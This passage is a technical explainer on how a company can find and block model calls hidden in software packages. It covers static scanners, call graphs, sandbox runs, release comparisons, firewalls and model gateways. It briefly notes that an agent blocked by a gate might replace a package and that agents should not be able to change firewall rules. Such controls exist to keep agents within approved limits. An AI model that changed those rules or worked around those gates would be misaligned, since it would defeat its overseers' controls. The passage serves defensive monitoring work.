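A scanner can't find a model call in a package it doesn't read. SafeDep's *Code Analysis* describes an experimental feature whose standard command scans only the application's own folder. To include installed packages, the user has to name their folder with the `--import-dir` option.

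Other tools have similar defaults. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, ignores `node_modules`, where npm installs packages, and `.venv`, a common location for Python packages. It also ignores compressed JavaScript files ending in `.min.js`. Snyk (2025) introduced an experimental AI-BOM scanner that reads the source code in a company's repositories but skips container images, which package a program with the files it needs to run.

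CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, used to install a Python project's dependencies before analysing it. GitHub announced in *CodeQL 2.16* (2024) that it was ending this for all existing configurations and expected no significant effect on results. The change is reasonable for a tool that mostly looks for mistakes in a project's own code, but a company enforcing a spawning ban also needs to search the dependencies.

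Cisco's tool can scan container images, which usually include installed packages. Its documentation says that it extracts "application source code", so it may not read the packages. A company can find out by scanning an image in which one package contains a known model call.

### A search of public repositories

Signature matching works at a very large scale. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* to find public GitHub projects that depend on models from Hugging Face. They call such software "LLMware" and wanted to study conflicts between its licences.

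The researchers searched for 363 signatures from 23 Python libraries, using a code search engine that covers repositories with at least five stars. They then parsed each matching file and discarded repositories that imported a library without calling it. After they removed copies of other projects, 28,065 repositories remained.

The researchers next tried to identify the models. Code often names a model in the call that loads it, as in `from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`, so they extracted these names and checked that each one existed on Hugging Face. This connected 12,180 repositories to 3,988 models. For the other 57% of repositories, the method found a library call but couldn't confirm a model. A company that bans every model call can still act on such a match, but one that approves particular models needs to know which model the code loads.

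The researchers checked 50 of the connections by hand, and all were correct. With a sample of that size, up to about 6% of the connections could still be wrong. The researchers did not measure how many projects the search missed. The search covered only the repositories' own code, so it would not have found a project that calls a model through a package like B.

Some of the 23 libraries are also used for models that a spawning ban may not cover. For example, timm, one of the five most common, is a library of image models. A company that reused these signatures would have to remove the irrelevant ones or accept more false alarms.

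### How accurate are the scanners?

A scanner's accuracy can be measured by its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of real model calls that it finds. Cisco claims that its language model eliminates false positives, but its documentation gives no measurements. Cisco does provide a command that customers can use to measure precision and recall on code they have already labelled. The SafeDep and Snyk guides also give no accuracy figures, and there seem to be no independent tests of these tools on model calls.

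The closest available evidence is for a different problem, finding endless loops in agents' code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) tests a scanner for these loops. The scanner's static stage flagged 340 candidates, of which 68 were real (20% precision). A language model then cut the list to 74 alerts without losing any of the 68, which raised precision to 92%. This suggests that a design like Cisco's can remove many false alarms. However, a general coding agent given the same job found only 50 of the 68 and produced many extra alerts, so adding a language model doesn't guarantee a good result.

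False alarms matter because most packages don't call models. Suppose a company scans 800 packages, of which 12 call a model. The scanner has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other packages. All these numbers are invented, but the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a model | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Doesn't call a model | 15.8 | 772.2 | 788 |
| Total | 26.6 | 773.4 | 800 |

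The scanner would find about 11 of the 12 packages and raise about 16 false alarms, so only 41% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.5% would increase that share to 73%.

An automatic gate that rejected every package with an alarm would therefore be wrong more often than right. It is better to hold the change until a person has looked at the matching lines. Reviewing the first 27 alarms at 15 minutes each would take a little under seven hours. The company can record each decision in its allowlist.

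Later changes would cause fewer alarms, but if an agent added 23 packages and none called a model, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about 37%. An agent whose change fails for this reason might replace a good package, so the message should include the matching line and explain that a person will decide.

A gate can also let through packages that call models. In this example, a package that raises no alarm has only about a 1 in 640 chance of calling a model. But the chance that the scanner misses at least one of the 12 packages that do is about 72%, assuming the misses are independent. They probably aren't, because a scanner that lacks a signature for one provider could miss every package that uses that provider. So while a clean scan is decent evidence about one package, it is poor evidence that the whole program makes no model calls.

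### Calls that seem unreachable

Call graphs are often incomplete, so a company takes a risk if it tries to reduce the false alarms by ignoring any model call that the call graph can't connect to the program.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked call graphs by running the programs. In asciinema, a tool that records terminal sessions, their scanner classed 123 functions as unreachable, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, a search tool, 19 of the 24 functions classed as unreachable ran. The researchers had picked two programs whose automatic and hand-made call graphs disagreed, so these rates are probably not typical.

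Because asciinema stores the user's chosen command as a value and runs it later, the scanner couldn't connect the two steps. Adding four missing links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. The scanner could make the same mistake with Package B if the package kept several address parsers in a list and picked one at run time.

Broader tests also found that call graphs miss calls. According to *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (2024), PyCG, a call-graph tool for Python, has a precision of 99.2% and a recall of about 69.9%. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a lower figure from 39 projects, where PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that researchers observed at run time. A path to a model call in the graph is therefore likely to be real, but a missing path is only weak evidence that the code makes no model call.

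A scanner may not warn analysts about the calls it misses. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes this problem in OPAL, a tool that builds call graphs for Java. In earlier research, OPAL handled only 6 of 16 test cases in which a program selects code by name while running. Analysts get no sign that the graph is incomplete and may assume that the missing functions never run.

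One remedy is to report "unknown" instead of "unreachable" when the graph looks incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried such a rule on asciinema, and it corrected 62 of the 113 wrong results but none of the five that concerned possible security problems. A company can use the call graph to decide which alarms to review first, but it shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because the graph has no path.

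### What a static scan can miss

Even a scanner that reads every installed package will miss some ordinary model calls:

- **Unknown services.** The signatures may not include a new provider, a company's internal model server or a package author's own server.
- **Addresses in settings.** The scanner needs the program's configuration as well as its code, and the configuration may differ between the test and live systems.
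- **Compiled code.** Many scanners need readable source code. *CPyGraph* (2026) presents a tool that analyses Python's compiled bytecode directly, and it worked on all 732 supported bytecode files in a test on real packages. Python packages can also contain machine code compiled from C or Rust, which needs other tools.
- **Code loaded later.** A program may download a plugin or an update after the scan. The new files need their own scan before they run.

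The scan can list the files it couldn't read and every web request whose destination it couldn't work out. A reviewer can then run the affected packages to see what they do.

### Running a package in isolation

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without access to the company's real files, keys or network. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a project that tests public packages in a sandbox. According to OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, the project records the files each package accesses, the addresses it connects to and the commands it runs, and tracks how these change over time. *Pack-A-Mal* (2025) explains that the test installs the package, imports it and executes its code in separate stages.

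For package A in the invoicing example, the record might look like this:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Install A, B and C | Connections to the npm registry |
| Import A | No connections |
| Clean a neatly typed address | No connections |
| Clean a messy address | A look-up of the provider's domain, then a connection to it |

Only the messy address triggers the call, and the connection appears in the record even if B uses no known model client.

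The record should include the domain names the package looks up and the IP addresses it contacts. In an example from *DySec* (2025), a package connected to three remote addresses during installation. A reviewer can't tell from an IP address alone whether it belongs to a registry or a model provider, and large hosting companies often use the same address for many customers.

It should also include child processes, the programs that the package starts. These would have been an important clue in the Nx compromise, where the install script tried to run AI command-line tools. A clean sandbox doesn't have these tools, so the attempt may fail. The company can install harmless stand-ins that have the same names and record each attempt to start them. For the most complete record, *QUT-DV25* (2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that can monitor activity from inside the kernel, during and after installation.

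A missing API key can hide a model call from network monitoring, because some clients stop with an error before they contact the provider. The tester can supply a dummy key and redirect the provider's domain to a stand-in server that logs the prompt and returns a plausible answer, so that the program continues. The program must accept the stand-in's security certificate, which may require extra setup.

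### Testing the functions that the program uses

Importing a package is often not enough to observe the calls it makes at run time. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds which of a package's functions a Python program uses and writes small tests that run them. The tool runs these tests in a sandbox and records network activity, processes and file changes.

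When researchers compared methods on compromised releases of two packages, Ultralytics and ctx, the function tests exposed malicious behaviour in both, while only importing the packages exposed none. The researchers were looking for malware, but a model call in B would also go undetected if nobody used B's functions.

Preflight also compares releases. For a program A, it lists what the new release of a package does, F(new, A), and removes everything the old release also did, F(old, A):

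```text
new behaviour = F(new, A) - F(old, A)
```

(This A stands for the whole program, not for package A.) If B 3.0.5 made no connections and B 3.1.0 contacts the provider, that connection is the only new behaviour. The comparison would catch this kind of ordinary update, which a lockfile review can easily miss, as long as both tests used a messy address.

Preflight's results depend heavily on which code the tests run. The researchers tried a compromised release of LiteLLM in two programs. The first used LiteLLM as an ordinary model client, and Preflight reported the release as clean because the program never ran the affected code. The second ran LiteLLM's proxy server, and Preflight reported the release as malicious. Both results were correct for the functions tested, but the first would mislead a company that later started using the proxy.

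Preflight raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or about 24 false alarms among 800 packages. A company enforcing a spawning ban should read the list of destinations rather than rely on the tool's verdict, because a legitimate package that openly calls a model isn't malware.

The tool uses a language model to write its tests. The nine tests in the study took 14 model calls and cost about three cents. A strict ban on model calls would need an exception for the tool, unless people write the tests instead. A static scan helps them do this, because a tester who knows that the call is in `parseWithModel` can choose an address that reaches it and confirm that the line ran.

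### Allowing only approved destinations

A sandbox shows what happened during a test. In the live system, the company can use a firewall to limit which services the program can connect to. The invoicing program might need its database, a tax-rate service and an email server, so the firewall would allow those three and block everything else.

A firewall that allows only approved destinations blocks connections to unknown model providers and package authors' servers, so it doesn't need a list of model providers. The firewall also logs the time and destination of each blocked attempt. If the log identifies the process, someone can trace the attempt to the program that made it.

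Blocking B's connection to its model could prevent a customer with a messy address from getting an invoice. The company could first record connections for a month without blocking them, then investigate any it can't explain. That month should include rare jobs such as end-of-month reports. If the ban covers development and testing machines, the company should apply the same restrictions to them. Agents must not be able to change the rules.

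Shared addresses are a bigger problem because a cloud company may offer file storage and language models at the same numerical address, so a rule that permits the address permits both. Filtering by domain name is more precise, but some services use one domain for many purposes. If the invoicing program is approved to call a model provider, the firewall also can't distinguish those calls from an unapproved call by B to the same provider.

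A firewall also won't stop a local model. If a separate program such as Ollama runs the model, the company can look for connections that stay on the machine, which ordinary network monitoring often leaves out. If the package loads the model into its own process, there may be no connection or child process to find, but a record of opened files should include the model's weights.

### Separate credentials for each component

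A company that allows some model calls needs to know which component made each one. If its customer-service chatbot and document search have different API keys, the provider's usage records will list their calls separately. A program that isn't meant to call a model, such as the invoicing program, should have no key.

This works well between programs but poorly within one, because packages in the same process can usually read the same environment variables and memory. A key for an approved package is therefore available to every other package in the process. To keep them apart, the company can move the approved feature into a separate service with its own key and limits on outgoing connections.

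Another option is a model gateway, an internal server through which all permitted model calls must pass. The gateway holds the provider's key and gives each component a separate token. It records the token, time and model for every request, and can reject requests from unapproved components. A firewall blocks direct connections to providers, including calls that use a package author's own key.

The gateway's log could show that the document search normally makes 200 calls a day but made 900 on Tuesday, after an update. A reviewer would then have good reason to compare the releases before and after the update. The log identifies the component whose token was used for a request, but not the line of code that made it. If an approved package and B share a process and a token, the reviewer would have to match request times with the program's own logs, or run the program in a sandbox, to find out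 which package made the call.
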